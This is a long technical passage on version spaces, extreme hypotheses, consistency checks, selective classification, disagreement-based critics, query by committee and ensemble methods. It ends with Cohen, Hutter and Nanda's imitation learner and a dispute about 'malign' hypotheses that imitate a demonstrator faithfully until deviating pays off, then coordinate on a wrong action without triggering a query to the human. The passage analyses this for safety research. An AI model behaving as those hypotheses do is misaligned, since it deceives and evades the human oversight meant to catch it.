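Each article the person read makes S more general, just enough to include it, and each article they skipped makes G more specific, just enough to exclude it. After five examples, only two hypotheses remain, "crime" and "crime, not local", and they disagree only about local crime articles. The answer is therefore settled for 12 of the 16 possible combinations of features.

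In a finite class, the boundaries S and G determine the whole version space, because a hypothesis is consistent exactly when it lies between a member of S and a member of G. Suppose h lies between s in S and g in G. Since s classifies every positive training example as positive and h is at least as general as s, h does too. Since g classifies every negative example as negative and h is at least as specific as g, h does too. So h is consistent. Conversely, repeatedly replacing any consistent hypothesis with a strictly more specific consistent one must end at a member of S, because the class is finite. Moving to more general hypotheses ends at a member of G in the same way.

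An ensemble of all members of S and G therefore flags exactly the disputed inputs. If every member of S outputs yes for an input, so does every consistent hypothesis, because each is at least as general as some member of S. If every member of G outputs no, so does every consistent hypothesis. In all other cases, some member of S outputs no and some member of G outputs yes.

The size of this ensemble depends on the class of hypotheses, and it can shrink as the class grows. With ten cues:

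| Hypotheses allowed | Consistent hypotheses | Members of S | Members of G |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cue alone | 10 | 10 | 10 (the same ones) |
| Every cue in a chosen set must be yes | 1,023 | 1 | 10 |
| Any function of the cues | 2^1022 | 1 | 1 |

None of the ten single-cue rules is more general than another, so each is both a most general and a most specific member of the class. Once the class includes "all" and "any", every other function of the cues lies between those two in generality.

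### One most specific hypothesis and 1,024 most general ones

Haussler (1988) showed in *Quantifying Inductive Bias* that the boundary G can grow exponentially with the number of training examples, even for conjunctions, which are rules that require every attribute in a chosen set to have a particular value.

Consider inputs with 20 yes/no attributes, arranged in ten pairs, and rules that answer yes when every attribute in a chosen set is yes. There are 11 training examples. One has all 20 attributes at yes and the label yes. Each of the other ten has both attributes of one pair at no, the remaining 18 at yes, and the label no. To reject the example for a given pair, a rule must require at least one attribute of that pair. It can require the first, the second or both, which gives three options for each pair and

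3^10 = 59,049

consistent rules. The most specific rule requires all 20 attributes, so S has one member. A most general rule requires exactly one attribute from each pair, so G has 2^10 = 1,024 members. Each further pair adds one training example and doubles G.

Here a small ensemble of conjunctions cannot even flag most disputed inputs. The disputed inputs are those with at least one yes in every pair, except the input with all 20 attributes at yes. They number 59,048 of the 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible inputs. An ensemble can flag a disputed input only if at least one member outputs yes on it. Each consistent rule requires at least ten attributes, so it outputs yes on at most 1,024 inputs, one of which is undisputed. Ten members can therefore flag at most 10,230 disputed inputs, or 17%. Flagging all of them takes all 1,024 members of G, because only one consistent rule outputs yes on an input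 with exactly one yes in each pair.

Two members are enough again if they need not be conjunctions. The rule "at least one yes in every pair" accepts an input exactly when some consistent conjunction does. It disagrees with the rule that requires all 20 attributes on all 59,048 disputed inputs and no others. Any version space has two such functions, one that accepts an input when some consistent hypothesis does and one that accepts it when every consistent hypothesis does. They may lie outside the hypothesis class, though, and in that case a learner that can represent only members of the class can't use them.

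### Two consistency checks for each input

A program can determine the outputs of these two functions without building either one. Hirsh (1992), in *Polynomial-Time Learning with Version Spaces*, took a step in this direction by keeping S but replacing G with a list of the examples labelled no. For the ten pairs, this means storing one rule and ten examples instead of 1,025 rules.

Hirsh, Mishra and Pitt (1997), in *Version Spaces Without Boundary Sets*, dropped both boundaries and worked directly on the training data. For a new input x, two questions are enough:

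1. If x joins the training data with the label yes, does any hypothesis in the class fit all of it?
2. If x joins the training data with the label no, does any hypothesis in the class fit all of it?

If hypotheses in the class can fit the training data with each label for x, consistent hypotheses disagree about x. If they can fit the data with only one label, every consistent hypothesis gives x that label. If they can't fit the data with either label, no hypothesis in the class fits even the original training data.

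For conjunctions, each question takes little work. The method in *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning* (Haussler, 1986) builds the most specific conjunction that covers all the examples labelled yes, then tests whether it covers any example labelled no. If it does, no conjunction fits all the examples, because every other conjunction that covers the yes examples is more general and so covers that no example too.

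Suppose an input has ten pairs of attributes, and in each pair the first is yes and the second is no. If the input is labelled yes, the most specific conjunction requires only the first attribute of each pair. Each example labelled no has the value no for one of those ten attributes, so the conjunction rejects all of these examples and the label yes is possible. If the input is labelled no, the most specific conjunction still requires all 20 attributes and rejects the input, so the label no is also possible and the input is disputed. Checking whether a label is possible takes at most 220 comparisons of single attributes, for 11 examples with 20 attributes each, and the program never lists the 1,024 rules in G.

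The checks also work where boundaries do not exist. Suppose a rule outputs yes when a measurement is at least t, and the training data contain a measurement of 0 labelled no and a measurement of 1 labelled yes. The rule fits these data for any t above 0 and up to and including 1. The most specific rule has t = 1, but there is no most general rule, because halving t always gives a more general rule that still fits. The checks can still show that the consistent rules disagree on a measurement of 0.3, because the rule with t = 0.2 outputs yes and the rule with t = 0.5 outputs no.

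Hirsh, Mishra and Pitt (2004), in *Version spaces and the consistency problem*, proved that efficient reasoning with version spaces is possible if and only if an efficient algorithm can decide whether some hypothesis in the class fits a given set of examples. This condition doesn't depend on the number of consistent hypotheses or the size of the version space's boundaries. One of their examples is the class of linear classifiers, which meets the condition even though its version spaces usually contain infinitely many hypotheses.

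Some classes don't meet the condition. In *Learning Conjunctive Concepts in Structural Domains*, Haussler (1989) studied rules about scenes with two objects, such as "one object is red and the other is large". The examples don't specify which object plays which part, so a rule can be matched to each scene in two ways, and the number of joint matchings doubles with every example. Both S and G can then grow exponentially. Deciding whether any rule fits the data is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can do it in polynomial time in the worst case.

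Narrowing the class can also make the checks harder. Checking whether any conjunction fits is easy, but Haussler's 1986 paper proves that finding the shortest one is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. Developers face this harder problem if they believe that the intended rule uses at most five attributes and want to flag only the inputs on which such short rules disagree. For a neural network, the check means training again with the new input included, and a failed attempt does not prove that no consistent network exists.

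### Goals that are weighted sums of known features

Ensembles are also useful when the hypotheses are goals and someone has to choose how an agent should act. Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007) considers an agent whose true reward is an unknown weighted sum of k known features, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. Infinitely many goals fit this description, but only k of them matter for two common questions.

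Let μ₁, …, μₖ be the average totals of the features that a policy (a rule for choosing actions) collects, with later amounts counting for less. If the true weights are w₁, …, wₖ, the value of the policy is

w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + … + wₖμₖ

This is a weighted average of the feature totals, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. The worst-case value over all possible goals is therefore the smallest μ, and it occurs at the goal that puts all its weight on that feature.

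Worst-case regret, the amount by which a policy can fall short of the best policy for the true goal, occurs at a single-feature goal as well. Write Rᵢ for the regret of a policy when only feature i counts. For any weights w, take the policy that is best for those weights. Its advantage over the chosen policy is the weighted average, over the features, of its advantage on each one. On feature i that advantage is at most Rᵢ, because Rᵢ compares the chosen policy with the best one for feature i. So

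regret under w ≤ w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ ≤ the largest Rᵢ

As an illustration, suppose an agent in CoinRun has three possible policies, and that the two features are collecting a displaced coin and reaching the right-hand end:

| Policy | Chance of getting the coin | Chance of reaching the end | Regret if only the coin counts | Regret if only the end counts | Regret if both count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
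| Take the coin and stop | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Run to the end | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Take the coin, then run to the end | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |

Taking the coin and then running to the end has the highest worst-case value (0.8) and the smallest worst-case regret (0.2). Designers who don't know which feature they should have rewarded can find this policy by checking two goals. They can do slightly better by randomizing: an agent that runs straight to the end one time in six, and otherwise takes the coin first, gets each feature with probability 0.83.

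Syed and Schapire treat the problem as a game in which the agent picks a policy and an opponent picks the feature weights. The agent's score is the value of its policy minus the value of the policy of an expert it has watched. The best policy's worst-case score is never negative. By von Neumann's minmax theorem, that score is the same if the opponent has to choose the weights first, and the agent can then pick the best policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the expert's. If some policy collects more of every feature than the expert's does, the agent can beat the expert whatever the true weights are.

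Their algorithm keeps one weight per feature. In each round it finds the best policy for the current weights, then moves weight towards the features on which that policy did worst compared with the expert. It returns an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds. The number of rounds that the theorem requires grows only with the logarithm of k. For a scaled error of 0.1, ten features need about 1,040 rounds and 1,000 features about 3,110. Using the k extreme goals therefore takes little computation even when k is large. Without an expert, the same method maximises the worst-case value itself.

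The algorithm assumes that developers know whether each feature is good or bad. If weights can also be negative, Syed and Schapire add the opposite of each of the k features and a feature that is always zero, for a total of 2k + 1 features. The zero feature serves only to let the other weights add up to less than one, so there are 2k extreme goals.

This result supports using the collection of single-cue models that a successful sequential search returns. If the intended score is a weighted average of ten cues, the ten single-cue models are the extreme hypotheses, and the intended score lies between their lowest and highest scores on every input.

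### The number of extremes depends on the shape

The limits on the weights determine whether a few extremes are enough for weighted sums. A linear hypothesis in m dimensions is a list of m weights, and its score on an input is the sum of the input's entries, each multiplied by its weight. The allowed lists of weights form a region in m-dimensional space. If the region is convex, meaning it contains every point between any two of its points, the highest and lowest scores on any input occur at extreme points, which do not lie between two other points of the region. A triangle's extreme points are its three corners.

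Three common limits give regions with very different numbers of extreme points:

| Region | Limit on the weights | Extreme points | For m = 10 | For m = 1,000 | Highest score on an input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-polytope | Sizes add up to at most 1 | 2m | 20 | 2,000 | Largest entry, ignoring signs |
| Cube | Each lies between −1 and 1 | 2^m | 1,024 | About 10^301 | Sum of all entries, ignoring signs |
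| Ball | Squares add up to at most 1 | Infinitely many | Infinitely many | Infinitely many | Length of the input |

The signed goals of Syed and Schapire form a cross-polytope, whose corners are the single features and their opposites. If developers instead know a separate range for each weight, the possible weights form a cube. Each corner of the cube is a different choice of signs, and none is redundant, because each gives the highest score on the input with the same signs. If the possible weights form a ball, every point on its surface gives the highest score on inputs that point in its direction.

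With ten cues, the set of extreme hypotheses can be finite or infinite. Suppose a linear model must output +1 when all the cues are +1 and −1 when they are all −1. The training data then require only that the ten weights add up to one. If the weights can't be negative, the possible weights form a region with ten corners, each a model that uses a single cue. If developers instead limit the sum of the squared weights, as a common training penalty does, the possible weights form a nine-dimensional ball, which has infinitely many extreme points.

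In few dimensions, a small ensemble can cover a ball well. Ten members spaced evenly around a circle are at most 18 degrees from any direction, so on any input they capture at least 95% of the spread, the gap between the highest and lowest possible scores. In 1,000 dimensions, ten randomly chosen members capture about 5% of it. For an input of length one, the possible scores run from −1 to 1, a spread of 2. A random direction in 1,000 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given one, so a random member's score typically has a size of about 1/√1000, or 0.032. Ten such scores cover a range of about 3.1 × 0.032 ≈ 0.1 on average.

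The captured spread grows very slowly as members are added. A million random members capture about 15% of the ball's spread, and capturing half would take roughly 10^64 members. The 2,000 corners of the cross-polytope capture all of the cross-polytope's spread, but only about 11% of the ball's spread on a typical input.

For a ball of known size, developers could correct the figure by multiplying the observed spread by 20. The result is a rough estimate, because the range of ten random scores varies from draw to draw by about a quarter of its average. The factor of 20 would be wrong for a region of a different shape or size, or if inductive bias made all the members lean the same way.

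An ensemble needs a large number of extreme points only if its members must cover every input and are chosen in advance. For a single known input, two extremes are enough, one giving the highest score and one the lowest. On a cube, each weight has the same sign as the corresponding input entry for the highest score and the opposite sign for the lowest, so finding them takes m decisions instead of a search through 2^m corners. On a ball, one member points towards the input and the other points directly away from it. As with the consistency checks, calculating the extremes for each input replaces a long list of members.

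### Where the extremes fall short

The result for weighted sums does not hold for goals that combine features in other ways. Suppose one policy gets only the coin half of the time and only the right-hand end the other half. A second policy gets both half of the time and neither the other half. Each policy averages 0.5 on each feature, so they have the same value under every weighted sum. But if the designers want the agent to bring the coin to the right-hand end, the first policy is worth 0 and the second 0.5.

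Developers can add the combination "both" to the list as a feature of its own. But ten features have 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more, so adding every combination makes the list of extremes exponentially long again.

The rules "all" and "any" cover non-linear combinations, but they cannot guide every choice either. "All" gives the least reward in every situation, so a policy's worst-case value over all consistent functions is its value under "all". But the two rules do not determine a policy's regret under the function the designers intended. Suppose one agent always gets the coin but never reaches the end, and another does the reverse. Each is worth 0 under "all" and 1 under "any", so neither rule gives a reason to prefer one agent. If the designers meant the coin, the second agent has the largest possible regret.

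Extremes built from an incomplete list of cues can miss conflicts that involve the omitted cues. If the list has nine of ten cues, "all" and "any" agree on the two mixed patterns in which the tenth cue opposes the other nine. These are only two of the 1,022 mixed patterns, but they may be the ones that occur. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the wall and the rightward direction still matched each other, so extremes built from only those two features would not have flagged a conflict.

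Syed and Schapire's guarantee allows for this problem. If the best weighted sum of the listed features differs from the true reward by at most ε in any situation, the allowed shortfall grows by 2ε/(1 − γ), where each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 adds 2, and an error of 0.5 adds 100, which is the largest possible value. The developers can't measure ε, because they don't know the true reward.

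The extreme hypotheses show which answers are possible but not how likely each one is. With ten cues, "all" gives no and "any" gives yes whether nine cues are yes or five. If the intended rule is equally likely to be any of the ten single cues, the right answer is yes with 90% probability in the first case and 50% in the second. Someone who can review only a few of the flagged inputs would want to start with the even splits, or with the conflicts that would do the most harm, but these two answers can't be used to rank the inputs.

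When each goal is a weighted sum, one extra ensemble member gives a policy's expected value, because the average of many weighted sums is the weighted sum with the average weights. Developers need probabilities for the goals to compute those weights, and counting hypotheses doesn't provide them. Riddle (1999) notes in lecture material on concept learning that every unobserved input splits an unrestricted version space exactly in half, so a vote among its hypotheses on that input is always a tie.

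A single wrong label can empty a version space. If one training example has all ten cues at yes but is labeled no, while others with the same cues are labeled yes, no function of the cues fits the data, so there are no extremes to use. Real features rarely match every label, so developers would have to accept hypotheses that make a few mistakes, and the set of extremes would then depend on how many mistakes they allow.

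The most general and most specific hypotheses flag only mixed inputs because the hypotheses can depend only on the cues. If hypotheses can depend on anything in the input, including the background of a photograph, these two extremes become useless. According to *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, the most general hypothesis then answers yes to everything except the examples labelled no, and the most specific one answers no to everything except the examples labelled yes. They disagree about every input outside the training data, so they flag even a new photograph in which all ten cues are yes.

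Such an alarm never misses a conflict, but it goes off on every new input. The consistency checks give the same result, because any new input can be given either label by some consistent hypothesis. A large neural network that can fit random labels comes close to this situation, so asking whether some network could disagree is not informative by itself. The pair can agree on an ordinary input because its members are restricted to functions of the cues, and this restriction cannot come from the training data.

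## Narrowing the set without listing it

Two extreme hypotheses can represent an exponentially large set only when developers know the cues and the kinds of rule that may combine them. Developers who lack this knowledge can still use the set without listing it. They can search it for one hypothesis that contradicts the model in use, get labels for inputs on which its hypotheses disagree, or keep only the hypotheses they consider most probable.

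### Answering only when every consistent hypothesis agrees

El-Yaniv and Wiener studied classifiers that may decline to answer in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010). A classifier's coverage is the share of inputs it answers. Their strategy takes any consistent hypothesis, answers with it wherever the whole version space agrees, and rejects all other inputs. If the intended hypothesis belongs to the class and the labels contain no errors, the strategy never makes a mistake. For linear classifiers, they test for agreement with the two consistency checks from the previous section, which avoids building the version space.

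They also prove that no other error-free strategy can answer more inputs. Suppose another strategy answers yes on an input where two consistent hypotheses disagree. Both hypotheses fit the training data, so the one that answers no may be the intended one, in which case the strategy is wrong.

The guarantee against mistakes holds whatever inputs arrive, but the guarantee of coverage assumes that new inputs come from the same conditions as the training data. For N hypotheses, X possible inputs and m training examples, the coverage is, with probability 1 − δ, at least

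1 − (1/m) × [ln 2 × min(N, X) + ln(1/δ)]

Suppose there are ten cues and each rule requires every cue in some nonempty subset of them, which gives 1,023 rules. Guaranteeing 90% coverage with 95% confidence takes about 7,100 examples. Finding one rule with 90% accuracy takes only about 100 under the standard bound, which depends on the logarithm of the number of rules. So learning where a rule is certainly right can take far more data than finding a rule with 90% accuracy.

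El-Yaniv and Wiener show that some classes need nearly that many examples. In their worst case, each rule labels a single item yes, so each item labeled no eliminates only one rule. Other classes need fewer. According to *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023), the star number determines the best possible rate. It is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains one hypothesis and, for each input in the set, another hypothesis that differs from the first on that input and agrees with it on the rest of the set. For ten cues, the star number is 9 if the rule uses a single cue, at least 252 if the rule requires a set of cues, and 1,022 if any function of the cues is possible.

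Some infinite classes have no coverage guarantee. El-Yaniv and Wiener place the two categories on two arcs that bulge towards each other and use straight lines as classifiers. A new point on an arc sticks out beyond the line joining its neighbours, so a line that fits every example can still give it the other label. The strategy therefore rejects every new input, however many examples it has. If the points come from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters instead, El-Yaniv and Wiener can guarantee substantial coverage with enough data.

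The same problem arises when a network could give any label to any new input, and the solution is again to restrict the class. *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (2026) applies the agreement rule to Lipschitz functions, whose output can change only at a limited rate as the input changes. If a training input has a score of +1 and scores can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, every consistent function is positive at inputs less than half a unit away. Beyond that, only other training examples can determine the sign. Someone must still choose the rate and the measure of distance.

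### Training a critic to dissent

Finding the consistent network that disagrees most with the model in use is computationally hard, so researchers train an approximation, called a critic, and measure how much it disagrees. The critic is only meant to show how wrong the model in use could be. D-BAT trains its second ensemble member in much the same way, but as a possible replacement for the first.

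*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) trains several classifiers to disagree with the model in use on new, unlabelled inputs while still fitting the training labels. The method gives disagreement a weight of about 1/N, where N is the number of training examples. Disagreeing on every new input then affects the training objective about as much as one training error, so there is little benefit in misclassifying a training example to increase disagreement. If the classifiers can disagree with the model much more on the new inputs than on familiar ones, the change in conditions may be harmful.

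Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use a single critic to put an upper limit on the model's error in new conditions:

error in new conditions ≤ error in training conditions + (disagreement with the critic in new conditions − disagreement with the critic in training conditions) + sampling allowance

Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of inputs from the training conditions, and the critic's predictions differ from the model's on 1% of those inputs and 31% of inputs from the new conditions. With 10,000 inputs from each set of conditions and 95% confidence, the allowance for sampling error is 2.7 percentage points. The upper limit on the model's error rate in the new conditions is then 2 + (31 − 1) + 2.7 = 34.7%.

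The bound assumes that the true labels disagree with the model no more often than the critic does. This is safe with ten cues and a critic that can be any function of them, because the best critic disagrees with the model on every mixed input, and no intended rule can disagree with it on more. If 18% of inputs are mixed, the model is wrong on at most 18% of inputs.

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on a wide range of image data sets and found that it held in practically every case, even where accuracy dropped by as much as 70%. Their critics were linear classifiers on features that the network had learned from the training data. They acknowledge that their assumption is equivalent to the bound, apart from sampling error, so the evidence for it comes from experiments. If a network's features omit a cue, as the CoinRun agent's internal state may have omitted the coin, a linear critic can't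 use that cue. It may then disagree little with the network and produce a bound that is too low.

The training loss can also make a critic agree with the model too often. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that two common losses for disagreement, including the one Rosenfeld and Garg introduced, can miss the greatest disagreement even when training minimises them perfectly. A small calculation with the loss from the 2022 test shows how. Suppose there are ten classes and an input is five times as common in the new conditions as in training. If the two parts of the objective have equal weight, the critic should contradict the model on this input, because disagreement there counts five times as much as agreement. But the loss rewards the critic for spreading probability evenly over the nine other classes. At the loss's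 minimum, the critic gives the model's class a probability of 1/6, or 17%, and each other class about 9%, so its most likely class is still the model's.

With only two classes, the same calculation gives the right answer. Marchant and colleagues propose a loss without this flaw, and it found more disagreement than the older losses in almost 80% of their test scenarios. A critic that disagrees only a little is therefore poor evidence that no model disagrees strongly.

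### How many labels identify the intended rule

A critic can expose a conflict, but determining which side is right takes labels from conditions in which the cues conflict. A yes/no label divides the remaining hypotheses into two groups and rules out one group. In the worst case the larger group survives, so singling out one of N hypotheses takes at least log₂ N labels.

| What the developers know about the rule | Consistent hypotheses | Labels needed in the worst case |
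|---|---|---|
| It uses one of 10 cues | 10 | 4 |
| It uses one of 1,000 cues | 1,000 | 10 |
| It requires every cue in some set of 10 | 1,023 | 10 |
| Changing any of 10 cues from no to yes never changes its answer to no | At least 2^252 | At least 252 |
| It may be any function of 10 cues | 2^1022 | 1,022 |

Developers can find the single cue that a rule depends on by choosing an input on which about half of the remaining cues are yes. The label eliminates one half, so repeating this reduces ten cues to five, then to at most three, two and one. To find a set of required cues, they use one input per cue, with that cue set to no and all the others to yes. The label is no exactly when the rule requires that cue. An arbitrary function needs a label for every mixed pattern, because the label of one pattern gives no information about the others.

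These counts assume that developers can choose the inputs. If only one cue disagrees with the other nine on each available input, a label that agrees with the nine eliminates only one cue, so finding the intended cue can take nine labels instead of four.

DivDis also uses labels on disputed inputs, but it uses them to choose among members it has already trained. Identifying one of 1,023 rules with ten labels requires only a way to tell which inputs divide the remaining rules, not a list of members.

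### Query by committee

A program can find such inputs by drawing two hypotheses at random from the version space and checking whether they disagree. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, analysed this method, which repeats four steps:

1. Take a random unlabelled input.
2. Draw two hypotheses from the version space, each with a chance proportional to its prior probability.
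3. If they give the same answer, discard the input.
4. If they differ, ask for the label and remove every hypothesis that contradicts it.

If a share F of the version space predicts yes on an input, the two draws differ with probability 2F(1 − F). Suppose ten single cues are still possible. An input that splits them five to five gets a label half of the time, and one that splits them nine to one gets a label 18% of the time. The label for the even split also provides more information, one bit, which is the most a yes/no answer can provide, compared with 0.47 bits on average for the nine-to-one split.

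Two members are enough only because the program draws a new pair for each input. If it kept the same pair, the first label on which they differed would contradict one of them, leaving one member and no further disagreement. A fixed pair can therefore lead to only one label request, and a fixed committee of M members to at most M − 1. A fresh pair can reveal a disagreement anywhere in the remaining version space.

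The stopping rule also depends on fresh draws. After n labels, the algorithm stops once more than

(1/ε) × ln[π²(n + 1)² / (3δ)]

inputs in a row have produced agreement, where ε is the error that the user will accept and δ the acceptable chance of failure. For ε = 1%, δ = 5% and ten labels, this is 898 inputs. If new pairs still disagreed on more than 1% of inputs, a run of 898 agreements would have a chance below 1 in 8,000. The same run from a fixed pair would show only that those two hypotheses are alike.

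Freund and colleagues assume that the intended rule is a random draw from the same prior distribution. The chance that a drawn hypothesis is wrong about an input then equals the chance that two draws disagree about it, which the stopping rule limits.

If each label is expected to provide at least some fixed amount of information, the number of labels needed to reach an error of ε provably grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. For one family of geometric problems, the expected information is more than 0.67 bits per label in any number of dimensions. Labelling random inputs reduces the error much more slowly. If the rule is a threshold between 0 and 1, ten labels, each at the midpoint of the interval where the threshold could still lie, shrink that interval to 1/1,024 of its original length, while the error after n random labels falls only in proportion to 1/n.

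Requesting the most informative label is not always enough, though. Suppose there are two independent thresholds, one for each of two kinds of input. A label for either kind can provide a full bit of information, so a program that maximises information might request labels for the first kind forever and never learn the second threshold. Query by committee draws its queries from the inputs that occur, so disagreements about the second kind keep appearing.

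Drawing fairly from the version space is difficult with neural networks, because each new training run draws from the distribution that inductive bias favours. If every run learns the same cue, as in Shah and colleagues' experiments, any two draws agree, so the algorithm requests no labels and stops as though it had succeeded. The guarantee fails in this case because the intended rule did not come from the same distribution as the draws.

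### Learners that know what they do not know

Sometimes a learner has to respond to each input in an order that nobody controls. In the KWIK ("knows what it knows") framework, the learner must either give an accurate answer or say "I don't know", after which it sees the correct answer. *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (2012) gives the formal condition that, with high probability, every answer is within a tolerance ε of the truth and the number of "I don't know"s stays below a polynomial in the size of the problem.

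*The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) cites an algorithm that, with N hypotheses and no noise, makes no mistakes and abstains at most N − 1 times. It abstains only when the remaining hypotheses disagree, so the correct answer then eliminates at least one of them.

The ten-cue example can reach this limit. Suppose the intended rule requires all ten cues, the class contains the 1,023 rules that each require one or more of the cues, and the mixed patterns arrive in order from fewest yes cues to most. When a pattern arrives, the rule that requires exactly its yes cues still fits all the earlier labels and outputs yes, while the intended rule outputs no. The learner therefore abstains on all 1,022 mixed patterns. Developers who choose the inputs need only ten labels to find the same rule.

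Allowing a few mistakes helps a great deal. The same 2016 paper cites an algorithm that makes at most r mistakes and abstains at most

(r + 1) × N^(1/(r + 1))

times. For 1,023 rules, one permitted mistake reduces the limit from 1,022 abstentions to about 64, and two reduce it to about 30. A simple strategy achieves the figure for one mistake. The learner abstains when at least √N hypotheses support each answer, which can happen at most √N times, and otherwise gives the majority answer. If that answer is wrong, fewer than √N hypotheses remain, and the learner can afford to abstain whenever they disagree.

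Even an infinite class can need few labels. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) describes a learner for noiseless linear functions of n variables. The learner answers if the new input is a weighted sum of inputs it has already seen, since the same weighted sum of their outputs gives the answer. Otherwise it abstains. Each abstention adds a new dimension to the inputs seen so far, so the learner abstains at most n times.

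Training inputs on which all ten cues agree cover only one of the ten dimensions. Nine more labels, each on an input where a different cue disagrees with the rest, determine the score on all 1,022 mixed patterns. These labels have to be numerical scores, because yes-or-no labels would not determine the weights. With noisy labels, the bound on the number needed grows to roughly n³/ε⁴ for n cues and a tolerance of ε, ignoring constants and logarithms. For ten cues and a tolerance of 0.1, that is about ten million, so the small count depends on exact labels.

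### Ensembles that keep learning

The dimension of a problem can also determine how many members an ensemble needs when the ensemble keeps receiving feedback. In a linear bandit, an agent chooses one option in each of T rounds. Each option has d known features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights, plus noise. Regret is again the shortfall from the best choice, here summed over all rounds.

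Thompson sampling, a standard method, draws new weights from the agent's current beliefs each round and picks the best option for those weights. Ensemble sampling avoids these repeated draws by keeping m models, each fitted to the same data with different random perturbations, and acting on one chosen at random each round.

*Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* (2023) proved that, with d weights to learn over T rounds, an ensemble of order d log T members is enough for the average loss per round to shrink towards zero. The ensemble needs enough spread that, for any option that might be best, some members rate it highly enough for it to be tried. It doesn't have to contain the right set of weights, out of infinitely many possible sets. The number of directions to cover grows exponentially with d, but the chance that m random members all miss a given direction falls exponentially with m, so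 m only has to grow roughly in proportion to d. The algorithm then uses the observed rewards to correct all the members together.

The proof gave a regret bound of order (d log T)^(5/2) × √T. *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (2026) kept the same ensemble size and improved the bound to about d^(3/2) × √T, which matches the bound for Thompson sampling up to logarithmic factors.

An ensemble's random perturbations persist from round to round, so they influence which options the agent tries and therefore which data the members learn from. A fixed committee has a similar difficulty. Hwang and Oh (2026), in *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles*, redraw the perturbations whenever the information about some direction has more than doubled since the last redraw. With this change, an ensemble of order d log d + d log log T is enough. For ten features and a million rounds, ignoring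 the constants in both formulas, that is about 49 members instead of 138.

The size cannot shrink much further in general. Hwang and Oh cite a proof that an ensemble with d/2 members or fewer, such as five members for ten features, can lose a fixed amount per round indefinitely on some problems. All of these results require a reward that follows every choice and is linear in known features. An ensemble trained once on matching cues and then deployed gets no such feedback.

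### Keeping the most probable hypotheses

The remaining approach keeps a list but limits its length. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) considers an agent that learns to imitate a demonstrator, such as a person, and can ask the demonstrator to take over at any time. Each hypothesis is a model of the demonstrator, with a prior weight that the agent updates whenever the demonstrator acts. The resulting posterior weight measures how probable the hypothesis is, given what the agent has seen.

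The agent ranks the hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those above it. Suppose the weights are 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and α is 0.1. The third hypothesis stays because it has 15/95, or about 16%, of the combined weight of the first three. The fourth drops out because it has only 5% of the combined weight of all four.

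This rule keeps at most 1/α hypotheses. The nth-heaviest hypothesis has at most 1/n of the combined weight of the n heaviest, so it can stay only if 1/n is at least α. If 2^k hypotheses have equal weight, keeping them all requires α to be 2^−k or less. For the 2^1022 functions of ten cues, α would have to be below 10^−307.

For each action, the agent finds the lowest probability that any hypothesis on the list assigns to it. It takes each action with that probability and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. If one hypothesis gives yes a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6, the agent says yes with probability 0.6, says no with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.3. If the hypotheses are definite rules that disagree about a mixed input, both minimums are zero and the agent always asks, which is El-Yaniv and Wiener's agreement rule applied to the list.

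Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model of the demonstrator stays on the list at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, a 99% guarantee requires α to be 1/102,400, which is small enough that all of them can stay on the list. Only data on which the hypotheses differ can shorten the list.

In one example of the method, an imitator learns from a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. The list could draw on 3^12 = 531,441 models of the agent's choices, and α was 10^−14, small enough to keep them all at first. Over 32,768 time steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. The theoretical limit, which applies to the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, is about 2 × 10^50 here. The method did far better than its guarantee, but the example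 was small and its hypotheses included the true model by design.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that training on the demonstrator's actions beforehand can raise the weight of the true model. If half of the weight lies on hypotheses that confidently predict the wrong action, one observation nearly doubles the true model's weight, but if only one hypothesis errs at each step, the true model's weight hardly changes. Training data with matching cues helps even less, because every consistent hypothesis predicts every label, so their relative weights never change and their order on the list depends entirely on the prior.

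### Whether the truth is on the list

Cohen and colleagues name two main weaknesses of their results. The class must contain the true model, which they consider unrealistic in many settings, and someone must choose α without knowing the true model's weight. In an online exchange about the method, these assumptions led to a dispute over whether a list of perhaps 100 hypotheses could be trusted. The worry was that some might be malign, predicting the demonstrator well until they could gain something by departing from those predictions. A list is safe as long as it also contains a good benign hypothesis, because the malign ones then cause a query when they disagree with the benign one.

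A critic argued that no realistic hypothesis gets everything right. Suppose the demonstrator has many small habits, and each of the top 100 hypotheses correctly predicts a different one. A benign hypothesis captures her dislike of certain flowers, and a malign one captures her fondness for butter. If her fondness for butter affects her actions first, the benign hypothesis loses weight and may drop off the list for good. The remaining malign hypotheses could then coordinate on a wrong action without triggering a query.

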